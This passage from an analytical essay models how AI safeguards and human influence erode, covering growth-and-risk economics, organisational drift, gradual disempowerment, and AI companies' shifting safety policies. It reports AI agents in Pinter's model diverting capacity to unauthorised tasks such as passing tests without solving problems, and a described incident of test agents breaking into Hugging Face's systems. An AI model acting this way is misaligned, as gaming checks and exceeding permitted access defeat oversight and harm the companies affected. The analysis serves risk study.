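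- **Extra consumption must lose value quickly, so γ must exceed 1.** As people get richer, another 1 percent of consumption then matters less and less to them, while the value of staying alive levels off. With γ = 1.5, the planner eventually halves the hazard rate each time consumption quadruples. With γ = 1, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but too slowly for the total to be finite.
- **Technology must keep growing fast enough.** Steady exponential growth is enough. Permanent stagnation leaves the hazard rate constant, which makes a catastrophe certain in the end.

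In this model, a poor society values consumption too much to give up any for safety, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner starts to cut consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now and eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely in this simulation.

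Faster growth lowers the total risk for two reasons. First, society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A sudden jump equivalent to ten years of growth would remove ten years of hazard and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Second, people who expect a richer future have more to lose, so they pay for more safety now.

The first reason applies to state hazard. If all the hazard is step hazard, faster growth doesn't change the total unless it also changes safety policy. Faster growth can raise the total if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the overall effect as ambiguous.

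A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate may be finite if the danger of experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace.

### Testing the argument

Trammell and Aschenbrenner test what happens if safety policy doesn't respond to technology. In their example, the hazard rate is proportional to technology, and safeguards reduce it by a factor of (1 + t)² after t years, however fast technology grows. If the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year and technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 2 percent. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, a catastrophe is certain eventually. Their conclusion about faster growth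 therefore depends on repair speeding up too.

The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* does not test decay. Its planner buys each year's protection in that year, so the model has no stock to wear out and no backlog of neglected repairs. The earlier version (Aschenbrenner, 2019) does include a stock of safety technology. Researchers add to that stock, and it never decays.

Adding a constant decay rate to the 2019 model would make the stock smaller but leave its long-run growth rate unchanged, because the number of researchers grows with the population. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, new safety ideas are proportional to the number of researchers, and output is proportional to ideas, then 5 percent annual decay would eventually leave the stock at a sixth of its size without decay. If safety spending reduces risk as strongly as it does in Aschenbrenner's simulation, the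 hazard rate would be about 70 percent higher for the same effort and consumption. The conditions for long-run survival would stay the same, but fewer societies would last long enough to benefit. If safeguards decay faster when technology advances faster, speeding up technology also weakens protection at each level of technology.

In the 2019 model, repair can fail even without decay. If a growing economy adds danger faster than research can add protection, the hazard rate keeps rising even when nearly everyone works on safety. Aschenbrenner calls this case "surprisingly possible", given the evidence that research yields diminishing returns.

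Trammell and Aschenbrenner also don't test what happens when danger is hard to see. Their planner knows the hazard rate and responds at once. The table adds a delay to their 2024 simulation at different growth rates, so that society always gives up the share of consumption that would have been right some years earlier.

| Chance of surviving indefinitely | 2% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
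|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 65% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 10-year delay | 58% | 74% | 78% | 52% |
| 20-year delay | 51% | 60% | 49% | Near 0% |

Faster growth is always safer if policy responds to technology without delay, but with a delay, technology gets further ahead of policy the faster it grows. Beyond some growth rate, this outweighs the time saved. In these examples, the safest growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the delay in years, so about 10 percent for a ten-year delay and 5 percent for a twenty-year one. The table leaves out the extra safety that people buy when they expect a richer future, which would improve the figures for fast growth somewhat. Models of AI takeoff often assume growth of 10 or 30 percent, and at those rates a delay of a decade or two greatly reduces safety.

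Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slowing technology lowers total risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. That condition is hard to meet at 2 percent growth, but at 30 percent, a society whose policy is always ten years late would already be safer growing more slowly.

They also leave out rival countries, although Aschenbrenner acknowledges that protection from extinction is a global public good and that countries are unlikely to pay for it optimally. Suppose two equal countries share the danger, and each counts only the benefit to its own people. With the values from the 2024 simulation, they start cutting consumption about two decades later than a single planner would. The hazard rate still falls eventually, but it is about three quarters higher at each level of technology, and the chance of survival drops from 65 to roughly 50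 percent.

Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, similarly concludes that if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually stop, but the result is still often inefficient. A catastrophe could happen before they stop. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can also end up racing when they expect it to leave them worse off.

### When a good record weakens protection

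Research on industrial accidents gives more reason to expect late repairs. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on several decades of work at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He pictured an organisation moving within a space that has three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

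Managers push for efficiency, which moves the organisation away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overwork. Both pressures tend to move it towards accidents. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but staff keep trying small variations in how they work, and the pressures favour the cheap and easy ones. The organisation can therefore drift towards an accident without anyone deciding to take more risk.

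Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each made decisions that reduced its safety margin, mostly to save time or money. None of them could see how much the others had reduced it. He argued that court reports on Bhopal and Chernobyl show the same kind of drift under competitive pressure, rather than a coincidence of independent errors.

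He also found that people often adapted to local safety improvements in ways that cancelled them out. A model that assumes every repair has its full effect will therefore overestimate safety. Technology also changes faster than management, and management faster than law, so the people who write the rules may be responding to conditions in the industry that have already changed.

A good safety record can weaken protection. Safety work prevents accidents, but the lack of accidents makes the work look unnecessary, and managers cut it. Safeguards then decline slowly, so the record stays good for a while and seems to justify the cut. The engineers Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson described this kind of complacency in 2006 as one of several recurring patterns behind accidents.

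Suppose an organisation starts with the stock of 4 from the inspection example and does just enough safety work to maintain it. As long as there are no accidents, managers cut that work at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years, the hazard rate has risen from about 1 in 2,700 a year to 1 in 950. After twenty years, it is about 1 in 250, and the safety budget is down 86 percent. The chance of getting through those twenty years without an accident is still 97 percent. A planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model would respond to the elevenfold rise in the hazard rate, but these managers keep cutting because they have seen no accidents.

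Computer simulations can show whether such pressures are enough to produce drift. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's account into a *system dynamics* model, which tracks how stocks and flows affect one another over time. Across various scenarios, pressure to perform led the simulated organisation to operate very close to the boundary, at high risk of a catastrophic failure. This shows that the theory is coherent, but not how common drift is. Rasmussen's cases can't show that either, because he chose only ones that ended in disaster.

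### How a backlog becomes a collapse

Repair can also fail when people see every problem and try to fix it. Rudolph and Repenning's *Disaster Dynamics* (2002) models an organisation facing a steady stream of interruptions, all of which it knows how to handle. They began with the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb at another airport had diverted both planes. The crew of one then had to deal with a limit on their working hours, a runway too narrow for normal manoeuvres, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. None of these problems was especially unusual, but as they built up, the crew communicated less clearly, and the captain began to take off without clearance.

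In Rudolph and Repenning's model, unresolved interruptions accumulate, and the growing backlog puts people under stress. A little stress makes them work faster, which shrinks the backlog. Beyond a certain point, more stress slows them down and the backlog grows, which adds to the stress. The simulations show that if the backlog gets too large, an organisation can shift from clearing it to falling further behind.

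An invented example shows where the tipping point comes from. Suppose a safety team with a backlog of B faults can clear B × (1 − B/40) of them a day. It works fastest with a backlog of 20, when it clears 10 a day. If 7.5 new faults arrive each day, the backlog settles at 10. A sudden batch of 15 more raises it to 25, and the team recovers because it now clears 9.4 a day. If the batch is instead 25, the backlog rises to 35, past the tipping point of 30, and the team falls further behind because it clears only 4.4 a day.

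Now suppose the safeguards slowly get worse, so that 9.6 faults arrive each day. The usual backlog rises only from 10 to 16, but the tipping point also falls, from 30 to 24, so the team can absorb a sudden batch of at most 8 faults, down from 20. If more than 10 faults arrive each day, the backlog grows without limit even without a sudden batch.

A model of AI safeguards that assumes a fixed amount of repair each month leaves out the possibility that repair falls just when faults increase. This could happen because the same people have to investigate incidents, maintain tests and review the next release.

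### Whether the warning comes in time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner may be right that richer people would pay for more safety if they could see the danger, and Rasmussen may be right that organisations under competitive pressure drift towards accidents. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether warning signs appear early and clearly enough to trigger repair before the system reaches a threshold. A late repair still prevents some damage if the damage rises smoothly, but it may prevent none after a threshold has been passed.

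In Aschenbrenner's simulation using the 2019 model, a temporary burst of economic growth makes the hazard rate rise faster at first but fall sooner, and improves the chance of long-run survival from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. An observer would see only the higher risk for hundreds of years. If the model is right, growth would wrongly appear to have made the world more dangerous. But people who trust the model could dismiss a real warning for just as long if it is wrong.

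Smaller incidents can help reveal a decline in safety if they are common enough. In the example of the shrinking safety budget, suppose near misses are a hundred times as frequent as accidents. The organisation would expect 0.6 near misses in the first decade and 2.3 in the second, too few to be confident of a trend. If near misses were a thousand times as frequent, the numbers would be 6 and 23, and the decline would be hard to overlook. A monitoring programme therefore has to track events that are far more common than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent and that become more frequent for the same reasons as the catastrophe.

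Someone must then act on the signs. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) identifies three obstacles to this: blind spots, denial of the risk, and structures that impede the flow of information. A substitute can also hide the decline, as fertiliser can hide the effects of thinning soil. Staff may also grow used to small failures and stop treating them as warnings (discussed further in the later section on AI safeguards).

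In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard rate at the fitted productivity. Near the end of the scenario's full-speed takeoff, capability doubles in three months. A laboratory that recognised the danger only at that point would have time to halve the hazard rate about once, and only if it immediately stopped serving customers and training new models.

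## Losses that build up without a single catastrophe

AI could also cause flow losses, small amounts of damage that recur or grow each year, like the harvests lost to thinning soil.

The same erosion of safeguards can increase both gradual losses and the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose AI agents make a million serious mistakes a year and monitoring catches 99 percent of them. The other 10,000 cost $100 each, or $1 million in total. Each also has a 1 in 100 million chance of starting a catastrophe, which adds up to a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. If monitoring weakens until it catches only 98 percent, twice as many mistakes get through, so the yearly cost and the hazard rate both double, though only the cost appears in financial accounts.

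Flow losses should therefore be easier to notice and repair than a rising hazard rate, but they get less attention in safety testing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists gradual and sudden loss of control as separate dangers. Leading AI companies typically test for the sudden kind, and for whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

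### Small harms that weaken society

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt disaster, the *decisive* hypothesis. Her alternative is the *accumulative* hypothesis, which has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local harm, such as fake videos, break-ins through household devices and lost jobs.
2. Each harm spreads through the parts of society connected to that system, rather than everywhere at once.
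3. The harms meet and make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the damage.
5. A further shock triggers a collapse from which nobody recovers.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and convincing fakes have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

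The early steps in the hypothesis are flow losses and the last is an absorbing catastrophe. A modeller could therefore represent the whole sequence with a hazard rate for the catastrophe that rises as flow losses accumulate.

The total loss depends heavily on how strongly the harms interact in step 3. Suppose five problems would each cost 2 percent of income on their own, or 10 percent in total. If each percentage point lost to one problem adds 0.1 points to the loss from each of the others, the total settles at 16.7 percent. If it adds 0.2 points, the total is 50 percent, and at 0.25 the losses grow without limit. Kasirzadeh gives no such numbers. She acknowledges that nobody is sure how the feedback loops interact and proposes simulations to find out.

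Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how damage could spread but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy did recover from the pandemic. A second objection is that so many small effects are impossible to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers could monitor for early warnings and critical thresholds. But she leaves locating those thresholds to later work, so the hypothesis is hard to test for now.

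### Disempowerment without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a decline that needs no triggering event. They call it *gradual disempowerment*, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests largely because they need people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
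2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards those who make the substitution. A company or government that keeps people in charge loses ground to those that don't.
4. As people become less necessary, they lose influence. Their votes and purchases count for less, and nobody has to treat them well to keep their cooperation.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it.
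6. Eventually people have no way to regain their influence.

States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent for the first premise, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. The argument doesn't require any AI to seek power or break a rule.

AI doesn't have to replace people completely for these losses to build up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI on its own. If those teams are more efficient but their work systematically departs from human values, important work could drift away from those values while many people still have jobs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small decreases in human control until people have already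 given up authority.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out differences between countries and the ways people would resist, such as organised protest and political conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Jedlička therefore expects AI to develop along several branching paths. He uses *social singularity* to mean the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

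Resistance could greatly reduce the losses from the five problems in the earlier example. At an interaction strength of 0.25, those losses grew without limit. If protests and new laws reduce each problem's loss by half a point for every point of loss it causes, the total levels off at 20 percent.

The criticism of Kasirzadeh is partly right. Her scenario includes riots and wars, and she allows for temporary recoveries, but conflict in it only adds to the damage. She doesn't explain why conflict would never force a government or company to change course.

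Jedlička's examples are less convincing against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and AI would remove that need. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues also expect security forces equipped with AI to suppress a revolt. Resistance would therefore have to come while people still had something to withhold. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that a gradual decline could last a long time before unrest interrupted it. The success of resistance, like that of other repairs, may depend on whether it comes early enough.

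Another objection is about ownership. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong discussion of the argument, one commenter asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If companies run by AI still pay their profits to human owners, a few people would hold power, rather than no one. The commenter also asks why no politician could win an election by promising to feed hungry voters instead of funding more AI. The commenter assumes that developers can prevent egregious lying by their AIs, that no world war breaks out, and that AIs don't gain strong rights, such as property rights, before they are fully aligned with human interests.

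In the discussion, one of the paper's authors mostly agreed that these conditions are important, but could still picture serious disempowerment without any of them failing completely, and expected the limits on AI rights to weaken first. The author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely. If so, it would also raise the hazard rate. Another participant put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or something similar at about 40 percent, compared with perhaps 10 percent for a direct takeover after safety measures. Both figures are personal guesses, and the 40 percent combines the two outcomes that the ownership objection is meant to separate.

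*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. A well-aligned AI could also warn its users that they were losing influence and suggest what to do about it.

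But people may not want the warning. As another LessWrong commenter points out, an AI that follows people's preferences will also follow their preference to avoid disruption. And an AI that serves a company does what the company wants, which may be bad for the company's former employees. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore still holds if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer or owner wants, but it is much weaker if "aligned" means that AI acts in the considered interests of humanity as a whole.

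The estimate also depends on how much influence people have to begin with. Even now, a majority of voters can't reliably get a particular data centre shut down. If people start with little influence, an analyst can attribute less of the later shortfall to AI.

Power concentrated in a few people is probably a likelier outcome than everyone losing power completely, as the critics argue. For a damage estimate, this mainly changes who loses. Someone who owns no company shares and has no bargaining power loses influence in both cases, although a human elite might later choose to share its power.

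### The present value of a growing loss

To compare a flow loss with other damage, economists convert it to a present value. Let r be the discount rate and g the growth rate of GDP. If AI costs a fixed share a of GDP every year, the loss in money grows at the rate g while discounting shrinks it at the rate r. Added up over all future years, its present value in years of today's GDP is

a ÷ (r − g)

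If the share itself grows by b each year, the present value is

b ÷ (r − g)²

The division happens twice because each year's extra loss lasts for ever, which makes it worth b ÷ (r − g) when it begins, and a new one begins every year. If people also repair a fraction δ of the accumulated loss each year, the present value falls to

b ÷ [(r − g) × (r − g + δ)]

The table compares a steady loss of 2.5 percent of GDP with a loss that starts at zero and grows by 0.05 percent of GDP each year. The last column adds repair of 5 percent a year. All values are in years of today's GDP.

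| r − g | Steady loss | Growing loss | Growing loss with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 3% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Lowering r − g, the discount rate minus GDP growth, from 3 to 1 percent triples the value of the steady loss but multiplies the value of the growing loss by nine. If GDP grows by 1.5 percent a year, the recent cut in the British discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent raises the value of the steady loss by 33 percent and that of the growing loss by 78 percent. Estimates of slow erosion are therefore more sensitive to the discount rate than estimates of steady damage.

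The difference comes from timing. When r − g is 1 percent, damage more than a century away makes up 74 percent of the growing loss's present value, compared with 37 percent for the steady loss. Nobody can know that AI damage will still be growing linearly by then. With repair, the loss levels off at 1 percent of GDP, so the estimate is smaller and varies by a factor of four across the table instead of nine.

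Fast economic growth creates a further problem, because the sum is infinite if g is as high as r. Economists usually avoid this by raising the discount rate when they expect people to get richer faster. Suppose r is 1 percent plus twice the growth rate. With growth of 2 percent, r − g is 3 percent and the growing loss is worth 0.56 years of GDP. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, r − g becomes 11 percent and the loss is worth 0.04 years of GDP, or about two weeks.

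The same erosion then looks one-thirteenth as large because the estimator assumes that AI makes everyone rich. If most of the gains go to a few owners, other people's losses need a lower discount rate because those people aren't getting much richer.

### A model with recurring losses

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Pinter (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy that keeps going despite repeated losses from AI. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses part of it for productive work and may divert the rest to a task the owner never authorised, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem.

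Diversion reduces output directly. It also raises the chance of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output at once. The probability of that loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is the total capacity diverted and ξ is how sensitive the economy is to diversion. This is the usual formula for turning a cumulative hazard into a probability, with ξX as the hazard. When a loss happens, workers and owners lose the same share of their income.

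Market prices partly limit diversion. When agents divert more capacity, useful AI work becomes scarcer and wages fall, so another hour of useful work earns the firm more. Because the agents care partly about profit, this gives them a reason to return to useful work. But a higher chance of a common loss makes diversion more attractive, because it lowers the profit agents can expect while their reward for the unauthorised task stays the same. The economy can settle at more than one level of diversion, and in one numerical example these levels were about 3, 35 and 87 percent of capacity.

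Pinter also extends the model over time, with households building AI capacity out of their savings. The example begins with a 4.88 percent chance of a common loss in each period. A loss of 20 percent of income then cuts saving, so the next period has 20 percent less AI capacity. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and agents divert less, which lowers the chance of another loss to 2.97 percent. By the formula, diversion must have fallen by about 40 percent. If no more losses occur, saving gradually rebuilds the capacity and the chance of a loss rises again.

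In this version of the model, the economy is safer after a loss only because it has less AI. Nobody learns from the event or improves a safeguard, so the risk rises again as income recovers. Better monitoring after losses could break that cycle, but if monitoring eroded between losses, the risk would return to a higher level each time.

Another extension could include such erosion. In it, firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, and an amount s of verification multiplies the agents' weight on the unauthorised task by e^(−s), in the same way that the safeguard stock reduces a hazard rate. Firms choose s once and it doesn't decay. If a modeller let it decay, the recurring loss would grow over time.

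Buying more verification doesn't always help in Pinter's model. If every firm buys more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and brings back some of the diversion. But shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare.

To gauge the size of these losses, Pinter asked four large language models, three times each, for plausible values for an imagined population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply a 0.10 to 1.33 percent yearly chance of a common loss that destroys 10 to 20 percent of income. Multiplying the chance by the size of the loss for each answer gives an expected loss of 0.01 to 0.24 percent of income a year. Even the highest figure, if constant, would have a present value of only 0.12 years of GDP when r − g is 2 percent.

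The language models' estimates are weak evidence that the losses are small. The models have no measurements of such events, and two of the 36 scenarios they described imply chances of about 68 and 83 percent. The questions also assumed that AI capability and human controls would stay fixed for the year, so the estimates exclude erosion.

### When income rises and influence falls

GDP can even rise while most people lose. In one of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more tasks, reducing the share that need human labour from 65 to 55 percent. Output rises by about 5 percent, wages fall by about 11 percent, and the chance of a common loss drops from 5.5 to 3.2 percent. A damage function based on GDP would show a richer and safer economy, even though every worker earned less. All income in the model goes to people as wages or dividends, so the owners could compensate the workers, but the model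 has no variable for whether workers could make them do so.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation. It represents influence as a number between 0 and 1. The loss is permanent only if this number is low and people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence.

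To put income and influence into the same estimate, a modeller has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. One simple formula is

welfare = income × influence^θ

where θ is the weight on influence. Suppose AI doubles income and halves influence. With θ = 0.5, welfare rises by 41 percent. With θ = 1, it doesn't change, and with θ = 2 it falls by half. The choice of θ determines whether the estimate shows a gain or a loss, and no market price reveals what θ should be.

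Several other measures could supplement GDP.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income after tax | Data on wages, benefits and share ownership | Influence, if people live well on payments they can't control |
| Labour's share of income | National accounts | Influence through votes or share ownership |
| Income people would give up to keep their influence | Surveys or real choices | Losses that people haven't noticed |
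| Influence score from 0 to 1 | Agreement on which decisions count, and whose influence | Whether people could regain what they have lost |
| Signs of disempowerment in AI conversations | Access to private records and judgements about users' values | Changes in laws, markets and ownership |
| Reversal tests | Trials in which people take a task back from AI | Systems that nobody dares to switch off |

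Income measures are the easiest to obtain, and a fall in labour's share of income would be an early sign that companies need people less. It would not measure whether governments or owners still respond to people.

Conversation records are more direct evidence of the problem, but they are easy to misread. *Who's in Charge?* points out that deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowerment. Someone who follows good tax advice has lost nothing, so counting how often people do what an AI recommends would exaggerate the damage. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing helpful assistance from harmful displacement and finding the thresholds beyond which people can't recover their influence.

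Reversal tests are probably the most useful addition, because they measure whether people could still recover control. Suppose a tax office switches off its AI system for one week each year. In the first year the staff handle 80 percent of the usual cases, and two years later they handle 50 percent. The office's output in a normal week may have risen throughout, but its ability to work without AI has fallen by about 21 percent a year. A modeller could use that figure as a decay rate. The same trial would be much riskier at a hospital or a power grid, where the loss of human control would also matter more.

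## What is known about the decay of AI safeguards

Nobody appears to have published a measured decay rate for AI safeguards. The loss of half the early safety knowledge in Gan's model is an assumption, as are the rates of 5 and 20 percent a year in the earlier examples. The available evidence consists of case studies from other industries, companies' revised promises, outside reviews and test results. It covers all four kinds of erosion, but most of it shows at best the direction of change, not the rate.

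### Drift: how a warning becomes normal

*Normalization of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to regard departures from a safety norm as normal after repeating them enough times without harm. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued against flying in such cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the launch killed all seven astronauts.

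Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same process. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

| Mechanism | Historical case | AI companies |
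|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | After delays to the shuttle schedule, people who urged caution had to prove a launch unsafe | In a race between companies and countries, a test that could delay a release looks like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each uneventful shuttle flight made the next approval easier | When a model passes its tests and causes no incident, people take this as proof that the model and the tests are sound |
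| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators handled small faults informally, so the information never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers work apart from product teams, and their findings may not be enough to stop a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

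If Barkett and colleagues are right, a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift, because the drift happens in how people carry out the steps. An audit that only checked for completed forms would miss it.

The three disasters Barkett and colleagues studied can't show how fast safeguards erode or, as they acknowledge, how often that erosion leads to failure. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. Suppose 5 percent of organisations in risky industries have a disaster, and all of those show the four mechanisms. If 80 percent of the safe organisations show them too, finding the mechanisms at a company raises its estimated chance of disaster only from 5 to 6 percent. If 20 percent of the safe ones do, the estimate rises to 21 percent. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry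 it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. That supports the theory, but it also suggests that the mechanisms are common, which makes them less useful for predicting disasters.

Barkett and colleagues list other weaknesses in the analogy. The relevant properties of an AI model are harder to observe than damage to a seal, which an engineer can inspect and measure. AI developers also know much more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. The researchers reply that awareness doesn't help if the organisation's structure stays the same, but concede that this is hard to verify.

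*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of actual AI incidents, is more cautious. It examines cases from 2026 in which AI agents under test reached real computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, all ran cybersecurity tests without the safeguards built into the commercial products. At OpenAI, staff saw signs of trouble in late May but did not escalate them, and testing resumed after a partial fix. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These events resemble the early stages of an industrial disaster, but Lemieux and Abouzeid treat normalization of deviance as a hypothesis. One episode per organisation cannot show that people repeatedly accepted a danger, and no record of decisions is long enough to test the idea.

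One of OpenAI's repairs could eventually provide a record of how a safeguard decays. Its staff must now pause any suspicious activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes. If the company logged every alert, an auditor could calculate the share on which staff failed to act in time, and check whether it rose over the years.

Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the public accounts of researchers who have left AI companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. Benton saw this pressure as an employee, but people who are content with their employer's safety work have less reason to resign and explain why, so a rise in the number of such accounts could be due to company growth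 as well as falling standards.

### Withdrawal: promises that companies changed

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023, according to its policy page. In criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin said that version 3, from February 2026, abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop development if the company could not give enough assurance about the risk. He also objected to a second, weaker framework with no binding rules for models that the company uses internally.

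Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility, and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons. Amodei (2026) explains the strategy behind this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a careful company raises standards across the industry, most effectively when it is in the lead. He considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

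The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce it. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the other developer.

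A smooth decay rate represents this kind of erosion badly, because the loss comes in jumps and can spread from one company to another. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance each year of cutting its safeguard stock by 1 in response to a rival's release. The average loss is 0.1 a year. Modelled as a smooth decline, that loss would raise the hazard rate by 11 percent in the first year. But a drop of 1 multiplies the hazard rate by 2.7, so a 10 percent chance of that drop raises the expected hazard rate by 17 percent.

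Dropping a commitment also does not always remove the protection it was meant to give. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitments, it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused parts of a model's development in early August, after tests showed that the model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Later that month, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily.

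These delays are evidence against the view that safeguards have simply declined. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of its announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. But a binding promise matters most when keeping it would seriously hurt the company, for example when a rival is about to take the lead, and a voluntary six-week delay doesn't show what a company would do then.

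Counting policy revisions wouldn't give a decay rate either, because a revision can make a policy stricter. Three further versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between late April and early July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Barkett and colleagues suggest that if a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, the revisions should follow competitive events and their wording should become more permissive.

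The test is good in principle, but the dates will often be ambiguous. If a major rival model comes out every month, every revision falls within about two weeks of a release, and each release also brings new information about safety. The wording of the revisions is probably a better guide. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so independent readers could judge whether each change made the policy stricter or looser, without knowing its date or what competitors were doing.

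### Wear: tests that lose their value with use

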